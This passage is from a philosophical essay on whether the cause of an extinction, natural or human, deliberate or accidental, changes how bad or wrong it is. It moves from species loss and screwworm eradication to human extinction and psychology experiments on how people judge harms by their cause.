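Aitken admitted that these differences are not enough to show that present-day extinctions are undesirable. Someone who saw no value in other species could accept all four and still not care. To show that these extinctions are undesirable, we need a claim about what is lost when a species disappears, and most such claims also apply to natural extinctions. If species are valuable in themselves, as Rolston thought, that value is lost whatever the cause. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that species have no interests and therefore no rights, and that we owe the duty to protect them to future people. But future people could miss a bird just as much if a volcano had wiped it out.

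In *On the Nature of Species and the Moral Significance of their Extinction* (2012), the philosopher Russell Powell warns that common-sense intuitions about extinction often fail under scrutiny. He regards all extinctions as similarly bad, so human causation adds wrongdoing but does not make the loss itself worse. Faria observes in *What (if anything) makes extinction bad?* that environmental scientists and the general public also seem to think extinction is bad whether nature or humans cause it.

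Suppose that two caves each contain a species of beetle found nowhere else. By evening, lava will fill one cave and a quarry company's rubble will fill the other. A biologist has time to collect beetles from only one. Only the company is doing something wrong, which may be a reason to fine it or stop its trucks, but that doesn't make the beetles in the quarry cave more valuable than the others. On Rolston's view, the biologist has a duty only to the beetles in the quarry cave, which is hard to accept if both species are good in their own right. Rolston warned against judging a thing's present value by its origin, and judging it by the origin of the threat would be a similar mistake.

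### Letting natural extinctions happen

Conservation managers cannot save every species, so they have to decide whether the cause of a decline should affect which ones they help. *Managing Natural Extinctions* (2025), by three researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia, argues that managers should allow extinctions that people did not cause, if they can identify them. The researchers' main reason is that extinctions make room for other species, so preventing all extinctions forever would stop ecosystems from changing.

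They suggest using computer models to estimate when a species would die out with and without each human threat. If people have made little difference, managers could let the species die out. The managers would first store its eggs, sperm or seeds and record its genome, in case later generations disagreed.

It is hard to find a species that meets this test. At the usual estimate of one extinction per million species per year, between 15,000 and 49,000 species should have died out naturally over the past 2,000 years. Yet there is little or no evidence of any natural extinction in the past few centuries. People may now contribute to nearly every extinction, or natural extinctions may go unnoticed among the millions of undescribed species.

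The researchers' main example is the Wollemi pine, a tree that people knew only from fossils until the 1990s, when a living population of fewer than 100 trees was found in a canyon in the Blue Mountains west of Sydney. The species had probably been declining since Australia drifted north and dried out, long before humans existed. Conservationists have planted it elsewhere, and nurseries sell it around the world. *Managing Natural Extinctions* suggests that this protection may be inappropriate if the original decline was natural. But climate change makes severe fires like those that threatened the canyon in 2019 and 2020 more likely. If a fire killed the last wild trees, a natural decline would have left them vulnerable, but people might have contributed to the fire.

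Even if the pine's decline were purely natural, that would not show that saving it was a mistake. Rolston said only that we have no duty to save such species, so we are free to save them if we want to. The Newcastle researchers go further and recommend not intervening. Their worry about freezing ecosystems has some merit if managers protect every species in its present place indefinitely, but protecting a few dozen trees in a canyon, and some more in gardens, hardly stops evolution.

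The researchers also argue that if human-caused extinctions are bad or wrong, it is equally justifiable to call natural ones neutral or not bad. They conflate the wrongness of an act with the badness of its result. A fatal landslide wrongs nobody, but the deaths are still bad. Managers with limited money have a good reason to put species that people have endangered first, because we have a special responsibility to repair damage we have done. They can do this and still regard natural extinctions as bad.

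### When extermination might be right

Rolston's exception for pests and disease organisms raises the question of when people may wipe out a species on purpose. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) considered three cases in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*. The 19 authors include ethicists, biologists and social scientists. By "full extinction" they mean eradicating a species everywhere outside holding facilities. The species would then be extinct in the wild, as smallpox is, though a few captive populations might remain. Rolston would still have objected to losing an ordinary species this way, because he thought zoos and botanical gardens preserve only a collection of individuals, cut off from the habitat that shaped them.

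| Target | Main harm | Alternative to full extinction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New World screwworm | Maggots eat the flesh of living animals and sometimes people | None that would end the suffering, in the authors' view | Most of the authors accept full extinction |
| Mosquitoes of the *Anopheles gambiae* group | They spread malaria, which kills upward of half a million people a year | Eliminate the malaria parasite instead | Full extinction not endorsed, though temporary local suppression may be necessary |
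| House mice, black rats and Norway rats on islands | They threaten many native species with extinction | Remove them only from the islands they have invaded | Not permissible if there is more than a negligible risk of global extinction |

Releasing sterile males has cleared the screwworm from whole regions, but the method is probably too expensive for most of South America. Researchers have therefore altered a strain so that its female larvae survive only if they get the antibiotic tetracycline. A factory could use this strain to release only males. If it didn't sterilize them, they would pass on the trait, and their daughters would die in the wild. A gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, could spread the trait through many more generations.

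Kaebnick and colleagues found the case for using such methods compelling mainly because of the suffering, and economic interest alone would not have been enough to persuade them. An infected animal can die slowly from sepsis, and the infection is hard to treat. APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* reports that the first animal confirmed in this year's US outbreak was a three-week-old calf with maggots around its navel. The Hastings Center essay, by four of the same authors, says the suffering of domestic animals moved the group most, since people have greater obligations to animals in their care than to wild ones.

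Against this, the authors weighed any value the fly has in itself and any good it does other species, perhaps by limiting the number of deer or feeding predators. They know of no serious ecological damage from its removal in North and Central America. But they acknowledge that scientists have not studied the fly's ecological role well, which is a reason for more research before anyone tries to remove it from the rest of its range.

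If the decision depended only on the amount of harm, the mosquitoes would be a stronger candidate than the screwworm. Malaria causes far more human suffering, and another mosquito would probably fill the role of any one species that was lost. The authors still did not endorse eradicating the mosquitoes, because the parasite can be attacked with vaccines, bed nets, better health care and perhaps a gene drive that makes mosquitoes unable to carry it. They point out that eliminating the parasite would also be a deliberate extinction, but an easier one to justify.

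The screwworm fly itself does the damage. The barrier at Darién did not protect animals in South America, even before the fly got past it. Gibbs reports that more than half of the US cases confirmed by early November had come in the previous 30 days. The group already saw the fly's return to Central America as a sign that only complete eradication might be permanent.

A gene drive that made rodents produce too many offspring of one sex could be kinder to them than poison and safer for other animals. But a modified rat might escape from an island and spread the drive through the rest of its species. Researchers are therefore trying to design drives that die out after a time or work only in particular populations.

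The authors admit that disgust may influence these judgements. People seem less troubled by the loss of parasites, even in conservation. Conservationists eradicated the condor louse while treating the endangered condors it lived on. In a later essay on the screwworm, The Hastings Center recommends slowing the decision down and involving the public, so that people can test their first reactions. It is less clear which public should decide, because Kaebnick and colleagues would normally give the most weight to people who live where a modified organism is released, but full extinction would remove the species for everyone.

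### Murder or self-defence?

People usually think it is worse to kill someone on purpose than through carelessness. Yet most of this group would accept a planned extinction of the screwworm, while the extinction of the dodo, which nobody planned, is much harder to defend. If human-caused extinction were like murder, the planned extinction would be the harder one to defend.

Self-defence is a closer comparison. People who kill an attacker may do so deliberately, and we judge them by how serious the threat was and whether milder means could have stopped it. Similar questions have been asked about the screwworm and the mosquitoes. The comparison is imperfect because a fly isn't responsible for what it does and many screwworms will never come near a cow. Nobody may kill a whole group of people because some of them are dangerous. Extermination can be acceptable here only because flies lack the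 moral standing of people, which is also why Rolston could make an exception for pests.

The comparison with murder also depends on the method. Releasing sterile males could in principle end the species without killing any adult flies in the wild. In Rolston's terms, this would be superkilling, though it would involve hardly any killing. Murder always takes a victim's life, whereas the main loss here would be of flies that will never exist.

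The aim behind an extinction can still make it worse. The dealer who pays a captain to kill the last whales so that the price of oil will rise acts as deliberately as people who campaign to eradicate the screwworm, and for a far worse reason. But when people openly propose an extinction, others can at least ask for their reasons and suggest alternatives before it is too late. Nobody proposed exterminating the dodo on Mauritius, so the people who caused its extinction never had to justify it.

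## Human extinction: what depends on the cause and what does not

The loss is equally great whether lava or a quarry company wipes out a species of beetle, but only the company would be to blame. Human extinction also raises the questions of how bad the outcome is and whether anyone acts wrongly. These are harder to keep apart for humans, because most ways of ending humanity would kill people, which is usually wrong as well as bad. Comparing four cases, each of which leaves no humans and no successors of any kind, helps to separate the two questions.

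- Childlessness: everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last people die of old age.
- Unstoppable asteroid: an asteroid kills everyone, and nobody could have prevented it.
- Neglected asteroid: the same asteroid kills everyone, but governments could have deflected it and decided not to pay for the mission.
- Steered asteroid: the asteroid would have missed the Earth, but a group that wants everyone dead pushes it onto a collision course.

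Steering the asteroid would be omnicide, the killing of every human being. All three asteroids kill the same people in the same way at the same time, so any moral difference between them must come from what people did or failed to do.

### If only the process matters

Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, distinguish going extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from being extinct, the condition that follows. On an equivalence view, human extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad, because once everyone is gone, nobody is left to be harmed by humanity's absence.

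Kellis and Torres lean towards this view. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a version of it in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), which argues that utilitarians should want people to be happy but need not want more happy people to exist. He saw no duty to keep the species going if everyone preferred not to have children.

By this standard the three asteroids are equally terrible, while childlessness is bad only if it makes the last people's lives worse. It might make them much worse, because the youngest would grow old with nobody to produce their food or nurse them.

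In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns reaches similar conclusions about wrongness using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a moral theory on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People may object only to what a principle would do to individuals, so those who never exist have no objection, and nobody can object merely because the universe would lose its only known rational beings. Finneron-Burns concludes that causing or allowing extinction is wrong only because of what existing people would go through, such as pain, early death and despair at the end of humanity.

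Despair might give someone an objection even to extinction through childlessness. A composer, for example, could be miserable because nobody will hear her music in a century. But a principle that required other people to have children for her sake would burden them far more, so they could reasonably reject it. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) likewise argues that some extinctions are permissible when they happen because people stop reproducing. Failing to stop an asteroid is different, because anyone's complaint about being killed is much stronger than anyone's complaint about paying for a rocket to deflect it.

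### The loss afterwards

On a further-loss view, the absence of humanity is bad in addition to the suffering and deaths that extinction involves. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. If extinction would be much worse than that, the difference seems to be that nobody would be left afterwards.

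Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths themselves in *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because a few survivors could rebuild a civilization that might last for millions of years.

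His comparison changes two things at once, since the war without survivors also kills more people. Kellis and Torres discuss a case that keeps the number of deaths the same. In each of two worlds, a man called Tom causes a catastrophe that kills 10 billion people. World A had 11 billion people, so a billion survive, but World B had only 10 billion, so nobody does. On an equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and Tom acted no more wrongly in World B than in World A. On a further-loss view, the catastrophe in World B is far worse. Whether Tom also acted more wrongly there depends on whether he had a duty to protect the future. A utilitarian would say he had this duty, while Finneron-Burns would consider only what Tom's victims went through.

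In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another 10 million years, assuming a steady population and an average lifetime of 100 years. That is more than 60,000 for every person alive today. If every happy life that extinction prevents counts as a loss, the deaths of the eight billion people alive today would add little to the total, and universal childlessness would be almost as bad as killing everyone. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted something like this. He thought it could be fine for some people to remain celibate, but that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view.

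Samuel Scheffler describes a further loss that doesn't depend on how many future lives there would have been. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will not die early, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thinks most people would be deeply upset and would lose interest in much of what they now do, such as searching for a cure for cancer. Fear of an early death can't explain this reaction. Part of Scheffler's explanation is that people who value something want it to last, and music, friendship and science would all end with humanity.

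Whether we count lives or valuable activities, this loss is the same in all four cases. The method of extinction can affect what else disappears. An asteroid would kill a great many animals that childlessness would spare, and Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would probably not threaten animals distantly related to us. But the steered asteroid kills no more animals than the unstoppable one, so the number of animals killed doesn't depend on whether someone sent it.

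Humanity's absence might also be an improvement. Mogensen cites the philosopher Todd May, who takes this possibility seriously because of how much torment people inflict on animals. Parfit leaned towards the opposite view in his last years, but said only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. If May's suspicion is right, the gain from humanity's absence would be the same whether an accident or a massacre caused it.

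### Can people who never exist lose anything?

In *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (2024), Jeff McMahan calls human extinction the worst outcome that is practically possible and tries to explain why. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), Roberts thinks his explanation is incomplete. McMahan starts from Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone who takes it better off but infertile. Roberts adds illustrative numbers to the example. If many people refuse the pill, everyone alive has a wellbeing of 8 and a great many future people have 10. If everybody takes it, everyone alive has 10, but nobody else is ever born.

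People who take the pill have no children and receive a benefit in return. McMahan thinks taking it would make things worse, even though everyone alive would benefit. He concludes that the reason must involve the people who could have had good lives, and that these possible people matter for their own sakes.

Roberts agrees that possible people matter, but she holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. The loss suffered by a child born into misery therefore counts. A happy child who is never conceived also loses something, in Roberts's sense, but this loss does not count. Her view fits the common opinion that it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not wrong to decide against having a happy one.

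McMahan objects to this view with the example of a distant planet that we could populate. Most people there would have good lives, but a smaller number would have lives not worth living. If the misery counted and the happiness did not, we would have to leave the planet empty, which seems wrong. Roberts replies that populating it is permissible because each possible person would have a very good chance of a good life. Parents may take a similar gamble for a child they already have.

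Roberts still ranks the populated planet below the empty one, because of the miserable minority. Humanity's future will surely include some miserable people too. By the same reasoning, a world in which everyone happily stopped having children would be better than one in which humanity flourished for a million years but a few people had wretched lives, a conclusion that is hard to accept.

McMahan admits that his view leads to a dilemma. If there is only a weak reason to create happy people, extinction is less bad than many of us believe. If the reason is much stronger, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. Neither philosopher needs to settle this to condemn steering the asteroid, because it takes away the rest of existing people's lives.

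### Wanting humanity to end

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans. The most prominent is David Benatar, who argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He distinguishes "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, from "killing-extinction", in which members of a species are killed until none are left. Benatar wants humanity to end only by dying-extinction, since killing people cuts their lives short. He even thinks it might be justifiable to create a few more people so that humanity could shrink gradually and the last generation would suffer less.

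Benatar's category of killing-extinction covers killing by humans and by nature, including all three asteroids, so his distinction does not separate attacks from natural hazards.

The neglected asteroid is the hardest case for Benatar. If governments deflect it, they save billions of people from early death, but they also allow many more to be born, and he thinks being born would harm every one of them. If these harms could outweigh the early deaths, he would have a reason to let the asteroid hit. To avoid that conclusion, he would have to say that we owe more to people who already exist than to people whose birth we could prevent.

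People who judge acts only by their results have a similar problem with the steered asteroid. Critics of negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimize suffering, often object that it would make killing everyone painlessly right. Knutsson (2017) replies that traditional utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, a traditional utilitarian would have to approve. The killer would cause no further loss by a utilitarian's reckoning, but would still have murdered eight billion people. The victims' rights explain what is wrong with omnicide better than the loss of future happiness does.

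The table compares the four positions. The utilitarian row assumes that future lives would be good on balance.

| | Childlessness | Unstoppable asteroid | Neglected asteroid | Steered asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Bad only if the last people suffer; not wrong | Terrible; nobody acts wrongly | Equally terrible; wrong to let it hit | Equally terrible; wrong |
| Further-loss view (traditional utilitarianism) | Almost as bad as the asteroids; wrong, according to Sidgwick | Terrible, mainly because of the lost future; nobody acts wrongly | Equally terrible; wrong to let it hit | Equally terrible; wrong |
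| Pro-extinctionism (Benatar) | Better than continuing; permissible | Bad deaths, followed by a better state; nobody acts wrongly | Same outcome; unclear whether letting it hit is wrong | Same outcome; wrong |
| Contractualism (Finneron-Burns), on wrongness only | Not wrong | Nobody acts wrongly | Wrong to let it hit | Wrong |

### Is it worse to be killed?

The table treats the three asteroids as equally bad for their victims, which some people would dispute. In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), Judith Jarvis Thomson remarked that it may matter a great deal morally whether a person dies of natural causes or is killed by someone else. But the cause could matter because of what the killer does, without making the death any worse for the victim.

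On the most widely accepted account, which Mogensen summarizes, death harms people to the extent that their lives would have been better if they had not died then. A forty-year-old woman killed by an asteroid loses the same years whether or not anyone steered it. Suppose a poisoner painlessly kills everyone one hour before an unstoppable asteroid would have hit. Each victim, and humanity as a whole, loses only an hour. On this account, the poisoner does little harm but still murders everyone on Earth.

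The case for the opposite answer is that some things are bad for people even if they never notice. Thomas Nagel argued in his essay *Death* (1970) that it is a misfortune to be betrayed by your friends, even if you never find out. If so, it may also be a misfortune to die because somebody thought your life worthless, which cannot happen when an asteroid hits by chance. Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, holds that death is bad partly because it thwarts our agency, and that each of us should have a say over what others do to us. An unguided asteroid would thwart people's plans as thoroughly as a steered one, but only the steered one would involve someone ignoring the victims' say.

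Ignoring someone's say wrongs them but does not always harm them. A stranger who naps in your house while you are away and leaves no trace has violated your right to decide who comes in, but you are no worse off. Nagel's example suggests that being killed out of contempt may involve some extra harm, but it is probably small. Few people would give up ten years of life to die in an accident rather than in an equally painless murder that nobody would ever discover.

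### Preventing a killing or preventing an accident

If it were much worse for someone to be killed than to die by accident, rescuers ought to prevent killings first. Suppose a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, one who slipped off a rock and one whom an enemy pushed. It would be strange to choose the one who was pushed for that reason alone. If the choice were between saving two people who had slipped and one who was pushed, it would surely be right to save the two. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) mentions a similar intuition that one killing does not seem as bad as four deaths, which he credits to Scheffler.

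Kieran Setiya's *Must Consequentialists Kill?* also supports treating the swimmers equally, although it addresses a different puzzle. Most people think it is wrong to kill one person even to stop five other killings. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that each of us has a special reason not to become a killer. Setiya rejects that explanation because we should not want anyone else to kill one person to save five either. Chappell (2017), in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*, takes him to mean that an ordinary killing is roughly as bad as an accidental death, and that killing someone as a means of preventing greater harm is especially bad. If ordinary killings are no worse than accidental deaths, there is no general reason to prevent them first.

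Chappell thinks that this special badness would keep multiplying. Killing one person to prevent five ordinary killings would have to be worse than the five, killing one person to prevent five killings of that special kind would have to be worse than 25 ordinary killings, and so on. It would then be far worse to kill someone to save others than for selfish reasons, which is implausible. A commenter suggested that Setiya might instead regard the danger to the five as damage already done, to which the new killing merely adds. Chappell found this reading plausible, but replied that it is surely a great improvement when people in danger survive. Cox and Hammerton also argue, in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (2021), that Setiya's account leaves out some features of the rule against killing.

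Another explanation of the rule relies on people's status. In a lecture on the trolley problem, Frances Kamm (2024) says that a side constraint on harming people takes priority over the greater good, rather than merely weighing against it. On one view she describes, these constraints are rights that reflect what it is to be a person. In earlier work, Kamm called this status inviolability. People are inviolable if nobody may kill them for the sake of others, and they remain so even when a murderer ignores that status.

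On this view, the right not to be killed limits what each of us may do, but does not give us the goal of minimizing killings. The group that could steer the asteroid has a very strict duty to leave it alone. But if a space agency can stop only one of two equally deadly asteroids, this right gives it no reason to choose the one that somebody aimed. The people in the aimed asteroid's path have a right not to be killed by the group, but no greater claim to the agency's help than the people in the other's path.

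Muñoz distinguishes reasons based on results, such as that five people will die, from reasons that respond to a situation, such as that someone has a right. If the wrongness of killing comes from reasons of the second sort, we can condemn the killer without pretending that the victims' deaths are a worse result. Muñoz thinks consequentialists undermine their own theory when they try to explain the wrongness of killing by calling the act itself bad. The theory is attractive only if the point of acting is to produce outcomes, and they abandon that idea when they treat two acts with the same effects so differently.

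There are still reasons to give priority to preventing killings. A killing involves a wrong as well as a death, and a world with fewer wrongs seems better, other things being equal. Stopping one murderer may deter others. Governments also have a special responsibility to protect people from attack, and anyone who sold the group its rockets has a special responsibility to help stop the attack. These reasons could justify preventing a killing rather than an otherwise equal danger, but they would hardly justify letting many more people die in an accident to prevent one murder.

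### What an attack permits

Nobody needs a moral justification for blowing up an asteroid, but if people are steering it, they have rights, and anyone who uses force against them must show that it is necessary and proportionate. If a phone call would persuade them to stop, bombing their control room would be wrong. If nothing else will work, almost everyone except pacifists would agree that killing them is permissible. The usual explanation is that by attacking others without justification, they have lost their right not to be killed in defence of their victims.

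When the asteroid is natural, nobody has lost any rights. Suppose a space agency could deflect it only with a rocket launch that would kill the thousand inhabitants of an island. The launch might well be justified by the number of lives saved, since everyone, including the islanders, would otherwise die. It would not be justified as self-defence against the islanders, because they threaten no one.

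Some people threaten others without being at fault. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined that you are trapped at the bottom of a well and someone throws an innocent person down it. The falling person will crush you unless you use your ray gun on them first. Thomson argued that you may fire, whereas McMahan thinks that the falling person is no more liable to attack than an innocent bystander. An engineer who steers the asteroid towards the Earth because someone has falsified her data is in much the same position as the falling person, and perhaps a machine that nobody can blame is too.

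Whether anyone is to blame depends on the cause of the extinction. P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that we resent people for the ill will or indifference they show towards us. If politicians had refused to pay for a mission to stop an asteroid, the people about to die could resent them. If no mission could have stopped it, there would be nobody to resent. People who deliberately steered an asteroid into Earth would have acted wrongly even if nobody was left to accuse or punish them, just as it is wrong to murder a hermit whom no one will miss.

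Bernard Williams used an alien invasion to ask whether people need an impartial justification for resisting. In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, he imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They know a great deal about human history and have concluded that their part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some people might feel they should side with the aliens if an impartial judge would do so. Williams thought the only question left to ask such people was "Which side are you on?" In his view, we can be loyal to humanity without showing that humans matter from the point of view of the universe.

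Peter Singer replied that people also ask this question in wars and racial conflicts, where it makes anyone who wonders which side is right look like a traitor. If loyalty to our species could justify resistance whatever the merits of the case, it is hard to see why loyalty to a race could not. This is a good objection to relying on loyalty alone, but the humans in Williams's story would have a better argument. If removing us means killing us, the aliens propose to kill billions of innocent people to make the universe better, which Kamm's side constraints forbid. An alien who felt no loyalty to humans could oppose the plan for the same reason.

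The aliens would have a stronger case if humans were about to destroy a hundred inhabited planets and could be stopped only by killing every human, because the aliens would then be defending others. Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody can give up the right to resist being killed, not even a criminal whom the state has justly condemned. Many people today would disagree, because a murderer has no right to shoot a police officer who is trying to save the victim. But even if the adults who planned the attack on the planets had lost their right to resist, their children would have done nothing wrong, and others could fight to protect them.

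## How people judge the same loss when its cause differs

Philosophers who ask whether it is worse to be killed than to die by accident usually rely on their own intuitions. Psychologists and economists have tested larger groups by describing the same loss with different causes. People usually judge the loss to be worse when humans caused it. This supports the philosophers who share that judgment only if people are responding to a real moral difference, and not misjudging how much was lost.

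### Elk, trees and seals

In *Judged seriousness of environmental losses*, Brown, Nannini and colleagues (2002) asked members of the public how serious various environmental losses were. They judged human-caused losses more serious than identical losses with natural causes. Most respondents' answers were consistent, and changing the mix of losses made little difference, so the result is unlikely to be noise.

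Brown, Peterson and colleagues (2005), in *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss is a matter of what caused it*, compared three human causes (illegal behaviour, carelessness, and economic and population growth) with natural events. People judged the loss of a herd of elk or a large stand of trees most serious when it resulted from illegal behaviour or carelessness, only slightly less serious when growth was the cause, and much less serious when the cause was natural. This fits Rolston's view that human-caused extinctions are morally distinct, but not his comparison with murder, since people judged losses from carelessness about as serious as losses from crime.

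Brown and colleagues suggest that natural losses often seem unavoidable and do not give people the same sense of violation or responsibility as losses caused by humans. Noguchi and Streeter (2016), in *Justice and the Natural World*, also found that people were more upset by events with human causes and thought them harder to justify. But neither reaction measures how much was lost, and "serious" can refer to the wrong done or to the size of the loss. A stolen bicycle is a more serious matter than one that falls into a river, although the owner has lost a bicycle either way.

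In a field experiment in the Netherlands, de Zeeuw, Bulte and colleagues asked people what they would pay to protect seals, and varied the stated cause of the threat (*The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP values*, 2004). People offered significantly more if humans had caused the problem, which the researchers call the "outrage effect". The researchers found no support for a separate hypothesis that moral responsibility matters. The amounts were hypothetical, and fell when the researchers used wording designed to make people answer more realistically.

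The same four economists also asked people in the Netherlands how much compensation they would demand, and found that people cared only about the outcome (Bulte, Gerking and colleagues, 2004, *Do Causes Of Environmental Problems Affect Hicksian Equivalent Surplus*). If people thought a human-caused decline was a bigger loss, they should have demanded more compensation for it too. Perhaps people had offered the extra money to right a wrong, or perhaps the answers depend on how researchers ask the question.

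Human fault can also make people less generous. The Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help* describes experiments by Hanna Zagefka and colleagues in which people were less willing to donate after reading about a disaster with a human cause, such as corrupt officials who had built substandard dams, than one with a natural cause, such as a tropical storm. The researchers attributed this partly to people's tendency to blame the victims of man-made disasters.

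### Lightning or a power line

People also prefer natural causes when they imagine being hurt themselves. In an experiment published in 2011, 185 people, mostly undergraduates, compared ten pairs of equally severe misfortunes. In one pair, they would suffer the same burns either from a nearby lightning strike or from stepping on a fallen power line. Across the pairs, 97 people showed a statistically significant preference for the natural versions, and nobody showed the opposite preference. People also considered most of the artificial versions worse and more dangerous.

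Another 91 people rated the pairs for responsibility and outrage. In nine of the ten pairs, they held someone else more responsible for the artificial version. The preference for natural hazards remained after the researchers allowed for this, although ten pairs are too few for a strong test. Some of the preferences are also hard to defend. People tended to prefer dying in a heatwave to dying of carbon monoxide from a faulty furnace, even though carbon monoxide poisoning is a much more peaceful death. They may have assumed that natural things are better, as the people Mill criticized did.

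### Adding up deliberate damage

Ratings of how serious a loss is can't be checked for mistakes, because they have no correct answer. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, psychologists at Princeton University, used losses that people could add up and reported the results in 2013 in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*.

In the first experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment had cut the employees' pay. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that people who thought the executive had done this on purpose rated the harm 39% higher than those who thought it was a mistake. Employees might suffer more if they learned that their boss had cut their pay deliberately, so the higher rating is not necessarily an error.

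The second experiment avoids this problem. Fifty-five people read about a water shortage and then briefly saw a list of the damage in dollars, such as $600 for lost crops. The correct total was $2,862. People who did not think anyone had deliberately caused the shortage estimated $2,753 on average. Those who read that a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120, which is 79% too high.

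Reports differ on what the first group read. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* and a blog post, *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), describe a natural drought. The association publishes the journal in which the paper appeared, so its version is more likely to be right. If so, the experiment compared a deliberate act with a natural event, and human involvement as well as intention could have caused the overestimate.

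People still overestimated the damage when they could earn money for accuracy, and when they could enter punitive damages separately. In other experiments, where the same person caused harm either deliberately or by accident, Ames and Fiske found that the desire to blame accounted for the whole effect. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* notes that they could not run this test on the drought because nobody was to blame for the lack of rain. A follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), also measured how persistently people blamed.

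Wrongdoing can change what people believe about the victim. Scientific American describes another set of experiments, in which people read about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Those who read that a nurse had cut off Ann's food supply for money thought her more able to feel pain than those who read that the nurse had taken good care of her. The researchers found a similar effect when they described Ann as a robot or a corpse.

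### When a side effect counts as intentional

Moral disapproval may also affect whether people call an act intentional. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme. The chairman knows that it will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care. Most people (82%) said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the story was changed so that the programme would help the environment, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

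By this standard, a whaling captain who accepts a species' extinction as a side effect of getting oil might count as destroying it intentionally, even though that is not his aim. Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans, and found that people still judged actions that cause harm as a by-product to be more moral than actions that cause it directly. But if researchers ask only whether someone caused an extinction intentionally, the answers may partly reflect how much people disapprove of the extinction.

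### Judgements about human extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about how people compare catastrophes with 2,507 participants, drawn from the British and American public and from students. In the basic version, people ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the last two, as Parfit did.

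| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

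All the increases over the basic version were statistically significant except the American one for sterility. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future. But in a sample recruited from the community of people who work on or care most about preventing such catastrophes, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version.

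Parfit had written about nuclear war, but Schubert and colleagues changed this to "a catastrophe" in their experiment because they saw no reason to specify its nature. Some participants may have imagined a war and others an asteroid. The results therefore show how much support the further-loss view has, but not whether people think extinction is worse if someone causes it deliberately than if a natural disaster does.

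Other surveys have asked how bad or how likely extinction is. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be about 30% for prevention to be the highest priority. In a later version of the paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, between 66% and 70% of people in each sample said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people to name the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next century. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI and 10% natural disasters. People can think a cause is likely without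 thinking it is especially bad, however.

Experiments that vary only the cause of human extinction are hard to find. *The End of the World*, a project at the research institute ORI, may produce some. It runs from May 2025 to April 2028, and its plans include surveys and experiments on both extinction and the disasters that might lead to it.

Experiments on lesser harms give some idea of how people might judge an AI. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, analysed answers from 625 people in Britain. Each person read nine stories, such as one about a failed attempt to evacuate a town before a tsunami, in which the main character was either a human or a machine. They rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each action was. On a scale from 0 to 1, with H for harm and I for intention, these equations fit the ratings of wrongness:

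Human: 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

Machine: 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

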